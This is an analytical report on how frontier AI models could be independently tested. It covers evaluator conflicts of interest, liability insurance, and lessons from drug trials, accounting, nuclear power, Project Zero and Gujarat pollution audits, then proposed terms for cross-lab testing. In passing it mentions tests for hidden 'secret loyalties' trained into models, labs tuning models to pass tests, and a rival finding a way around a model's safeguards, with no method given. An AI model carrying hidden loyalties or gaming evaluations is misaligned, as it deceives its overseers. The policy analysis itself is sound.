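Labs already have much of the control they need to shop for a lenient evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that labs largely decide who tests, who pays and what is made public. Trying several evaluators before a release is harder, because there are few of them and they get little time. But governments are trying to create a larger market. Connecticut's pilot scheme can approve up to five verification organizations, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026,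 would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones. Licensing keeps out the worst evaluators but still lets a lab choose the most lenient of those that remain.

### Motives that point the other way

A lab may stress danger because it wants regulation that would burden its competitors more than itself. Suppose a law requires safety audits that cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion and 20% for a startup that takes in $100 million. The motive depends on which companies the law covers. The FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to the largest developers, so a big lab couldn't use them against startups. It could still gain if it met the requirements more cheaply than other big labs.

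A lab that wants regulation has reason to exaggerate dangers common to all frontier models, including its own, while a lab that wants customers has reason to exaggerate flaws found only in its competitor's models. Labs also warn about common dangers out of sincere worry, so readers can't infer a lab's motive from a warning alone.

The details of the rules a lab supports are better evidence. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the labs' proposals. OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors and have the government set only the audit methods, while Anthropic would have the government set the safety outcomes. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, considers OpenAI's version the weakest. Neither proposal proves that a lab is seeking an advantage, but a lab's support for a rule it would struggle to meet would be reassuring.

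A lab may also praise a competitor's model to look fair. The praise loses the lab few sales if it concerns something few customers care about, such as resistance to an obscure attack, and it makes the lab's criticism elsewhere more believable. Readers can look for this by checking whether the lab's own model ever loses to a competitor's on something that affects sales.

Evaluators can also have reasons to overstate risk. A firm that sells monitoring software gains from alarming results, and a non-profit whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may find it easier to raise money after finding signs of one. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The movement's beliefs would push an evaluator towards overstating risk, while friendships with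 lab staff would push it towards understating risk. When an evaluator has both, readers can't tell which way it leans by counting its ties.

Whether a tie leads evaluators to overstate or understate risk sometimes depends on the topic. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, consider tests for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model favor a particular person or organisation. Evaluators in the US executive branch have a strong reason to catch a model that favors its developer, but no such reason to catch one that favors the executive branch. A government institute could therefore test strictly for the first kind of loyalty and never test for the second. For this reason, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman want Congress to set up its own technical team.

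### Making insurers judge the risk

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes replacing auditors hired by developers with insurers. The government would require developers to carry liability insurance and would check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would then assess the developers, using their own specialists or hired evaluators, and could make cover conditional on safety fixes. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

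An insurer's advantage over an auditor is that it loses money if it underestimates the risk, while an auditor earns the same fee either way. Suppose an insurer charges a lab $6 million a year for $500 million of cover. If the chance of a full payout is 1% a year, the insurer pays out $5 million a year on average and makes a profit of $1 million. If the chance is really 2%, it pays out $10 million a year on average and loses $4 million.

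Supporters of hired verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their electrical goods. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, and that people who buy electrical goods today want them to be safe because they themselves would get hurt. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought it, so customers put less pressure on the developer.

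Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, its average cost to society is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy stops at $500 million expects to pay only $50,000 of that, so it has almost no financial reason to investigate. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment, reduce the extreme risks too. That seems right for some dangers, but a lab could contain its models well and still release one that helps people make biological weapons.

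The most serious objections come from cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers had too little data, relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often saved nothing. Insurers also kept their checks light to avoid losing clients to competitors, the same problem as evaluator shopping. They directed some of their help toward shielding clients from lawsuits, for example by bringing in lawyers to keep the details of an incident out of court.

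Weil answers that insurers have priced new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors, by charging more when they had little evidence. But many are now avoiding AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of coverage. CSIS also finds that insurers can't see how their clients use and control AI, and it recommends licensing independent verifiers to provide that information. Insurers would then depend on the evaluators they were supposed to replace, although an evaluator working for an insurer has a client that wants an accurate answer.

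Trout thinks insurance could work if lawmakers design the requirement carefully. Trout expects a broad requirement with low limits to fail, because insurers would underprice cover to win business and collect data, and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only a few frontier developers to carry $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, with no self-insurance. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million, so the labs would need to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would have to force the insurance industry to provide cover jointly.

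*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) describes a mutual in which labs would share losses and review each other's incidents. Sharing losses would weaken the labs' incentive to go easy on each other. For example, if five labs split losses equally and one overlooks a flaw in another's model with an expected cost of $50 million, the lenient lab's expected share is $10 million. This works only for losses the mutual can pay, and the labs would still be reviewing competitors.

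The proposal's supporters have their own interests. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though it didn't fund the 2025 paper. Dattani, the METR board member, is one of the company's founders. The founders disclosed their ties to evaluators and labs when they argued for insurance in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. A specialist insurer benefits if lawmakers believe the risk is serious enough to require insurance, but when it competes for a lab's business, it has a reason to understate that risk.

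## Learning from industries where competitors review each other

Other industries have faced these incentives for decades. Drug companies pay for trials that compare their products with competitors'. American accounting firms inspected each other until 2002, and nuclear operators still inspect each other. Google publishes security flaws in other companies' software. Pollution auditors in Gujarat, in western India, didn't compete with the factories they checked, but they depended on them for work. Gujarat is the only one of these five cases in which researchers tested a remedy with a randomised experiment.

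### Drug companies testing competitors' products

A drug company that wants to show its product beats a competitor's usually pays for the trial. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined 42 reports of trials comparing the newer antipsychotics, which doctors use to treat schizophrenia. Drug companies had funded 33 of them. For 30 of the funded trials, Heres and colleagues hid the drugs' names and doses in the summary and asked two doctors, who didn't know who had paid, which drug had come out ahead. The doctors picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. If both drugs in each trial had been equally likely to come out ahead, the odds against the sponsor's drug winning at least 27 times would be about 240,000 to 1.

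When trials compared the same two drugs, the one that did better depended on which manufacturer had paid. The two drugs can't both have been better, so sponsors paying only for trials they expect to win doesn't fully explain why they win this often.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports and found many choices that could have tilted the results:

- Some trials used doses that put the competitor's drug at a disadvantage. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that more brings extra side effects without extra benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while some competitors allowed up to 12 mg. Competitors often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg works best.
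- Some drugs need a slow build-up to the full dose. In a short trial, a drug that doesn't need one gets a head start.
- Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began testing newer drugs against it, so some patients may already have tried it without success. Reports seldom made clear whether the trial had excluded them.
- A sponsor can choose an outcome it is sure to win on, for example by measuring weight gain against a drug that doctors already know causes it.
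- Some trials aimed to show only that the sponsor's drug was about as good, and set the bar at just over 60% of the competitor's effect. Suppose the competitor's drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points. The sponsor could then declare the two equivalent even if its own drug might lower the score by little more than 12.
- Reports often described good results in detail and gave bad ones a brief sentence at the end, or left them out.

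None of this required fraud. Heres and colleagues stress that most of the problems were subtle and that they can't prove any of them changed a result. They also found that company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

Later reviews found a similar pattern across medicine. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers in a 2017 Cochrane review and found that industry-funded studies were 27% more likely than others to report favorable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Maria Elena Flacco and colleagues (2015) studied head-to-head trials published in 2011. Of the 57 company-funded trials that set out to show a product was equivalent or no worse, 55 produced the result the sponsor wanted. Competitors almost never ran a trial together. Only 23 of 182 company-funded trials were sponsored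 by two companies, and only three of those compared the two companies' products against each other.

The data in these trials may be more trustworthy than the summaries. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled blinded trials of the same group of drugs, using patients' symptom scores instead of the sponsors' conclusions. The circular ranking disappeared, with olanzapine ahead of risperidone and both ahead of quetiapine. Adjusting for sponsorship changed the ranking little.

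Of the five cases, this one is most like a lab testing a competitor's model without the competitor's involvement. Reasoning effort and the harness correspond to the dose, and a tester can get them wrong without noticing. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to recommend the dose for its own drug, and a lab could likewise ask its competitor to recommend settings. Rerunning a disputed test on a released model takes only days, while rerunning a drug trial can take years.

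### Accounting firms reviewing each other

American accounting firms began reviewing each other in the 1970s, at first voluntarily. By the 1990s, firms that audited public companies had to have another firm review them every three years. The reviewers checked the firm's quality controls and looked at a sample of its audits. About 1,200 firms, which audited some 17,000 companies, took part, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The board supervised the reviews on the public's behalf, but the firms funded the board through their dues. A firm generally chose and paid its own reviewer.

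In the best-known review, Deloitte & Touche examined the work of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Both were among the five largest accounting firms. Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Deloitte extended its checks because of Enron, but still gave Andersen a clean opinion about a month after the bankruptcy. It had looked at 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte had also carried out the previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems.

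Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists the faults Deloitte found: poor documentation of some procedures, weak communication with clients' audit committees and shortcomings in the letters in which managers vouch for their figures. These faults didn't change the overall verdict.

The clean opinion doesn't prove that Deloitte was lenient with Andersen. A firm can have adequate controls and still botch one audit, and the extra checks mainly covered Andersen's policies, guidance and training on the kinds of accounting that Enron had got wrong. But there is broader evidence of leniency. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had examined peer reviews of the five largest firms. CNN (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the staff found what they considered major mistakes, which the final assessments often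 ignored. By most accounts, no firm of that size had ever failed a review. With only five large firms, each reviewer could expect one of the others to review it in turn, so they all stood to gain from mutual leniency.

The firms also kept their overseer, the Public Oversight Board, weak. In January 2000 the SEC announced that PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules among its own people. The SEC had asked the board to check the other large firms for similar problems, but that May the profession cut off funding for the checks. The firms then agreed to more limited ones. By January 2002 the board still hadn't received documents it had requested the previous July, and it voted to disband. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), by Congress's audit office, GAO, adds that the profession had refused to make the board the client for peer reviews, so the reviewers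 kept working for the firms they reviewed.

Some evidence favors the old system. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that accounting firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones, so clients seem to have learned something from the results. But the scheme included about 1,200 firms, so nearly all the reviews were of smaller firms, and a small firm could choose among many reviewers it would never have to review in return. Peer review may have worked fairly well for small firms but badly for the five firms that mattered most. The board's own proposal for a successor also treated large and small firms differently. Employees of a new institute would inspect any firm with more than 100 public clients. Competitors would still review the smaller firms, but the institute would choose and pay the reviewers.

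Congress went further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board has its own inspectors and is funded by fees that public companies and brokers must pay. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. In 2023 its inspectors found that the four largest firms had signed off about a quarter of the audits they checked without enough evidence. That is far from a record with no failures, though the share can't stand for all audits because the inspectors deliberately pick some risky ones.

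Inspectors with no stake in the business can still be weak or careless. The Project On Government Oversight calculated in *Audit Watchdog’s Failure to Do Its Job Leaves Economy at Risk* that the PCAOB could have fined the four largest audit firms at least $1.6 billion since it began, but had fined them $6.5 million. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. In 2019, it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on training exams. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reviews the research on both systems and still describes the choice between self-regulation and outside regulation as controversial.

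Reciprocal tests between AI labs look a lot like peer review among the big accounting firms, because there are only a few labs and each tester is also a subject. But anyone can query a released model, while outsiders couldn't see an accounting firm's working papers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to create a body like the PCAOB that would accredit AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that labs can't shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business if audits became routine but would also have to answer to the new body. The KPMG leak suggests that cooling-off periods matter even with a strong inspectorate, since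 a former inspector can tell a new employer what will be inspected.

### Nuclear operators and their shared institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident also hurt companies that had no part in it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had other reactors of the same design shut down for changes and stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. By December, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

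Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and people on loan from other operators spends around two weeks at each plant watching how it runs. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and gives its owner a detailed, unpublished report. At a yearly meeting, the operators' chief executives learn how each other's plants did.

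In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. INPO deserves only part of the credit for this improvement, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience.

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators took INPO seriously because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. They also had financial incentives. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum is now about $160 million per reactor, so an operator whose staff overlook a serious problem while reviewing another company's plant may have to help pay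 for the resulting accident. In 1979 the maximum was $5 million, so the fear of closure probably mattered more in the early years.

Peer pressure needed the backing of a regulator. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, hadn't done enough in response. After the closure INPO sent the company a scathing letter, and in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. INPO's private warnings had much more effect once the NRC had shown that ignoring them could lead to a shutdown.

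The combination of INPO and the NRC has failed too. Neither caught the damage that workers found in 2002 during repairs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

AI labs are partly in the same position as the nuclear operators, since a serious accident at one lab would hurt the others' reputations. But in 1979 most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so an operator could admit a weakness to its peers without losing customers to them. AI labs sell to the same customers, so knowing about a lab's weaknesses is valuable to its competitors.

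Offshore oil drilling is a better guide than nuclear power to what happens when the members of a safety body compete. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO. It warned that oil companies compete in a way that nuclear operators don't, and said the institute should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. The companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute anyway. The testing body that leading AI labs have discussed could easily end up inside an industry lobbying group too.

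### Google publishing other companies' security flaws

Google started Project Zero in 2014. Its researchers look for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When they find one, they tell the maker privately and give it 90 days to fix the problem. Google then publishes the technical details even if there is still no fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

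According to Google's own figures, the team reported 376 flaws under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021, including 96 in Microsoft's products, 85 in Apple's and 60 in Google's. The makers fixed 93% of the 376. Fixes took 52 days on average in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Google averaged 44 days, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Google may simply be faster, but its engineers also know the policy and the people behind it well.

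In January 2015, Google published details of a Windows flaw on schedule, although Microsoft had asked it to wait two more days for Microsoft's regular monthly update. Microsoft's Chris Betz wrote that the decision felt more like a "gotcha" than a matter of principle, and that customers might suffer for it. Supporters of deadlines replied that companies used to leave known flaws open for months or years, and that attackers may find the same flaws independently. The next month Google kept the deadline but changed the part of the rule that had caused needless harm, adding a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that have a fix scheduled.

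In 2019, Google's Project Zero described a set of websites that hacked visitors' iPhones. Apple didn't dispute that the flaws were real, and had fixed them months earlier, but it said the post gave a false impression of mass attacks. According to Apple, the hackers had used fewer than a dozen sites, aimed at the Uyghur community, for about two months, not the two years Google had implied. The argument was also about whose products the story covered, since news reports had already said that the same sites targeted Android and Windows, which Google's post hadn't mentioned. Google stood by its research.

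Competitors have also retaliated without ending their reviews of each other's products. In 2017 Microsoft's researchers found a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, and criticised Google for publishing the code for the fix before all users had received it. Each company went on reporting flaws in the other's products. Software companies would find it hard to keep going easy on each other, because independent researchers look for the same flaws and would expose a company that kept one quiet.

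Project Zero is encouraging for cross-lab tests because Google has a competing interest and its technical findings still hold up. A security report usually comes with code that triggers the flaw, so the maker can confirm it within hours. Some findings about AI models are nearly as easy to confirm, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to give dangerous instructions. A claim that one model is more deceptive than another is much harder to check because it depends on how the tester defines and counts deception. A disclosure deadline also assumes the company can fix the problem. A software company can usually repair one faulty function, but a lab may have to retrain its model, and even that may not remove the behavior.

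### Choosing and paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an auditing firm to three years in a row with the same factory, and let the state's pollution board strike off firms that filed false reports.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that many pollution audits of factories were worthless. A factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit for soot and dust, and 73% of the readings fell just below it. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit.

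The researchers worked with the pollution board to test a different system at 473 plants. They picked about half at random to stay under the old rules and made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. That covered the cost of proper measurements and was nearly twice what the other plants paid.
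- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that by 80%, to around 5%. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. The auditors already knew how to take accurate readings and didn't need to be replaced with more honest people.

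A 20% chance of a re-check was a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants, and each independently has that chance, the probability that the engineers re-check at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants within the limit hardly changed. A good explanation is that accurate reports exposed the dirtiest plants to penalties that the pollution board seldom used for smaller violations. The board ordered or threatened closures or power cuts in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

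Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting work.

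The pollution board approved a version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns auditors across the state. India's national audit rules also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

The Gujarat experiment provides strong evidence about evaluators that depend on the labs for work, but little about rivals testing each other. It also had advantages that AI testing lacks. More than 30 auditing firms took part each year, and they measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so any of them could replace another. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and a newcomer might spend weeks learning how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client takes a lot of work, and that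 would suit AI labs better than randomly assigning a new evaluator for every model.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

A reviewer's competing interest doesn't determine whether its review will be honest. Google benefits when Microsoft looks careless, but its findings about Microsoft are sound. Deloitte passed Andersen in its review, even though it might have gained clients by failing the firm.

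| Case | Who chose the reviewer | Who could check the findings | Who could act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotic trials | The sponsor | Other researchers, slowly and at great cost | Doctors and drug regulators |
| Accounting before 2002 | The firm under review | Overseers who relied on the firms for money | Mainly the profession itself |
| Nuclear power | INPO | The NRC, through its own inspections | The NRC, the insurer and other operators |
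| Project Zero | Google | The software's maker, and everyone after publication | The maker, under a public deadline |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | Engineers who repeated 20% of readings | The pollution board |

The most important condition is that someone else can check the findings and has a reason to do so. The auditors who worked under both systems in Gujarat showed that this matters more than a reviewer's good intentions. Where outsiders can check only part of a report, they should rely on that part. The symptom scores in the antipsychotic trials were more reliable than the sponsors' summaries, and the flaws Project Zero reported were more reliable than its account of who had suffered from them.

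The company under review also must not be able to replace a reviewer it dislikes or cut off the reviewer's funding. American accounting firms could do both, since they chose their reviewers and paid for the overseer. Project Zero avoids the problem because it needs no permission to examine software already on sale. A lab can likewise test a competitor's released model without permission, but it needs the competitor's agreement to get access before release.

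Someone must also be able to act on a bad result. Peach Bottom's owner tolerated INPO's criticism until the NRC closed the plant, and Gujarat's factories cut pollution only where they expected a penalty.

Fixing the rules in advance gives reviewers fewer ways to favor themselves. Google's disclosure deadline leaves it little room to time a disclosure to embarrass a competitor most, though it still chooses which products to examine. Sponsors of antipsychotic trials could choose the doses, outcomes and wording, so a little bias in each was enough to favor their own drugs.

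INPO seems to work even though it keeps its reports secret. Its reviewers share the cost of a disaster, and a regulator with its own inspectors also checks the plants and can close them. Secrecy is probably tolerable when both are true. Embedded evaluators at AI labs also work in secret, but they lose little money if they miss a danger, and no American regulator inspects the same systems with the power to shut them down. The labs also choose their evaluators. This makes embedded evaluators more like accounting reviewers before 2002 than INPO's reviewers. The cheapest improvement would be to copy Gujarat's re-checks by having a second evaluator, which the lab hasn't chosen, repeat a random sample of the first one's tests.

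## Agreeing terms for a test between two competing labs

When a lab queries a competitor's released model as a customer, the terms of service limit what it may do with the answers. To test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards turned off, it needs the competitor's help. Two labs that want to test each other's models seriously therefore need an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic reached one for their 2025 exchange and tried to negotiate another in 2026.

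### The 2026 agreement that fell through

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the second agreement, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Earlier in 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding plan to run a series of tests on each other's models to find flaws and potential dangers. Each would use the other's API, the interface through which customers' software queries a model. The plan covered only models already on sale, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

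OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's AI got as far as contracts. The labs then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to the podcast The AI Daily Brief, quoted in Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

Ehsan guesses that the lawyers may have advised against it because a lab that reveals where its model breaks is harmed at once, while the safety benefit is spread thinly across everyone. That is plausible for unreleased models, but this draft covered products the other lab could already buy. Ehsan also raises liability, which is a better guess because a formal warning from a competitor creates a legal record whether or not the model is on sale. Or the people involved may have had more urgent work. These are all guesses, and the collapse is weak evidence that labs can't agree on such a test, since the same two labs had agreed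 on one a year earlier.

### What the agreement has to settle

| Term | What the labs have to decide | A sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Which ones, and whether any are unreleased | Name exact versions, since labs sometimes update a model without renaming it |
| Access | Ordinary queries or something deeper, and which safeguards stay on | The same access in both directions, on accounts that the developer's abuse filters won't suspend |
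| Data | Who keeps the questions, answers and logs, and for how long | A neutral third party holds one sealed copy |
| Use of results | Whether the tester may use them in research, training or sales | Safety research only |
| Right of reply | How long the developer has to respond, and whether it can demand changes | Two weeks to correct factual errors, with its reply printed alongside the report |
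| Publication | What comes out, when, and who can stop it | Both reports on a date fixed before testing starts |
| Serious danger | What counts as one, who hears about it and how soon | Named contacts and a deadline measured in hours |

Timing is probably the hardest term to agree on. A test before release can stop a dangerous launch, but the competitor running it learns what is coming and roughly when. Testing after release reveals much less, but by then people are already using the model. A possible compromise is to run the full set of tests on released models and only a short list, covering the worst dangers, on unreleased ones.

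The labs also have to agree on what data each keeps after the test. The tester's questions need protecting as well as the model's answers, because a developer that keeps the questions could train its next model to pass. But if both labs delete everything, nobody can check a disputed finding later, and the developer loses the logs that would show whether the tester had been copying its model. The labs can solve most of this by leaving one copy with a third party that opens it only if there is a dispute. The ties described earlier make it hard to agree on a third party.

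The clause on using results needs to cover advertising as well as training. Otherwise, a tester's sales staff could show customers the most damaging page of the report the day it comes out. The clause should also specify whether the tester may use what it learns to make its own models safer, because a safety technique can also improve a product. There is a good case for allowing this, since the purpose of the test is to make models safer.

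For serious dangers, the labs can adopt Project Zero's seven-day deadline. Suppose a tester finds a question that reliably gets a model to help with a biological weapon. It could phone a named contact the same day and allow seven days for the developer to fix the problem or dispute it. If the model were still on sale unchanged after that, the tester could tell a government institute. Publishing the technical details, as Google does, would be reckless, so any public warning should describe the type of danger and leave out the method. The confidentiality clause needs an explicit exception for these disclosures, or the tester might have to break the contract to report the danger.

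### Elon Musk's proposal

Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, wants something much broader than a deal between two labs. In an interview The Economist published on July 23, 2026, he suggested that the leading labs hold a safety call every week or two and give each other a week or two of access to new models before release. The government would step in only if a lab flagged a problem and the developer did nothing about it. As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that doesn't include xAI, but they don't share unreleased models.

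Musk proposed the idea again at the All-In Summit on September 14, this time with xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies as participants, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*. Every lab already has tests for dangers such as help with bioweapons or deliberate deception, and Musk wants each to run its own tests on the other labs' models. *Elon Musk’s bold AI safety idea* (The News International, 2026) reports that competitors could go public if the developer ignored a warning. Musk thinks the labs could start immediately, without waiting for new laws or a new international body.

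Musk's argument is partly about skill. He doubts that officials who don't work at the frontier can judge whether a model is fit for release, and competitors clearly can. Their tests also differ from the developer's. In *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, 李's Chinese transcript of the summit talk, Musk compares a developer to an author who no longer sees the typos in a manuscript, and worries that labs tune their models to pass particular tests. He also suggests making the tests open source, which would let more people use them but also make it easier to tune a model to pass.

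Musk told The Economist that competitors won't hesitate to say that a lab should delay its model, according to a transcript by 赵 in *马斯克最新访谈*. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, reportedly called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Suleyman isn't a neutral judge, since Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, has invested in Anthropic and builds models itself. Ehsan thinks Microsoft could also profit by selling externally checked models to banks, hospitals and governments. Musk also has an interest, because xAI would get an early look at every competitor's next model.

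There has been one real case of a competitor warning about a rival's models. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary, according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). The government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic withdrew them. A Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. Both models were available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

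Musk cites this as an example of the US government stopping a model because a competitor warned about it. It supports the claim that rivals have the skill to find serious flaws. It is weaker evidence about rivals' motives, because Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor and runs much of its computing. Amazon had a lot to lose from the warning, which makes the warning more believable than the same one from a lab with no stake in Anthropic. The episode also shows why a testing agreement needs the clause on serious dangers, which would have settled in advance whether Anthropic heard first and how long it had to respond.

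### The case against

Critics worry most about secrets. Ehsan argues that privileged access reveals a model's abilities and weak points to the company best able to exploit them. The tester could also use the answers for distillation, which means training its own model on them. Musk replies that the logs would show distillation. They probably would if the tester sent millions of queries, but they can't show what its engineers learned from a few hundred ordinary ones. A strict promise not to keep the other lab's data could also rule out keeping the logs.

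The second worry is sabotage. 虎嗅网's *马斯克预测AI五年内超越人类智能，十年后人类丧失主导权* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the July interview, calls the scheme's use of hostility clever game theory but expects competitors to paralyse it quickly through strategic obstruction and copying. Obstruction wouldn't take many bad actors. If five labs test each new model and each has a 10% chance of raising an unfounded objection, the chance of at least one such objection is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If an objection delays a launch by two weeks, about two launches in five would be late for no good reason. Musk's version limits the damage because competitors have no veto and can only complain to the government or the public. Even so, few labs would want to launch a model on the day a competitor called it unsafe.

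Labs might also go easy on each other. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs could certify each other, which would make it harder for new companies to enter the market but do little to improve safety. Musk's scheme would bring the same few companies together every couple of weeks for years, and the earlier calculation suggests that mutual leniency lasts best in such long relationships. For now, sabotage seems more likely, since Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have been fighting in court and on social media, although Musk says they could put their differences aside. Leniency could become the bigger problem if the labs got used to working together.

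Musk also likens the scheme to American film ratings, which Hollywood set up to keep the government from censoring films. But rival studios don't rate each other's films. The ratings board employs parents with no ties to the film business, and people from studios and cinemas take part only when a film-maker appeals. The comparison therefore supports an independent body that the industry pays for.

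### Terms of service

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product or to train competing models. OpenAI and Google have similar rules. A lab that tests a competitor's model in order to improve its own could easily break these rules, even if it pays full price and tells nobody.

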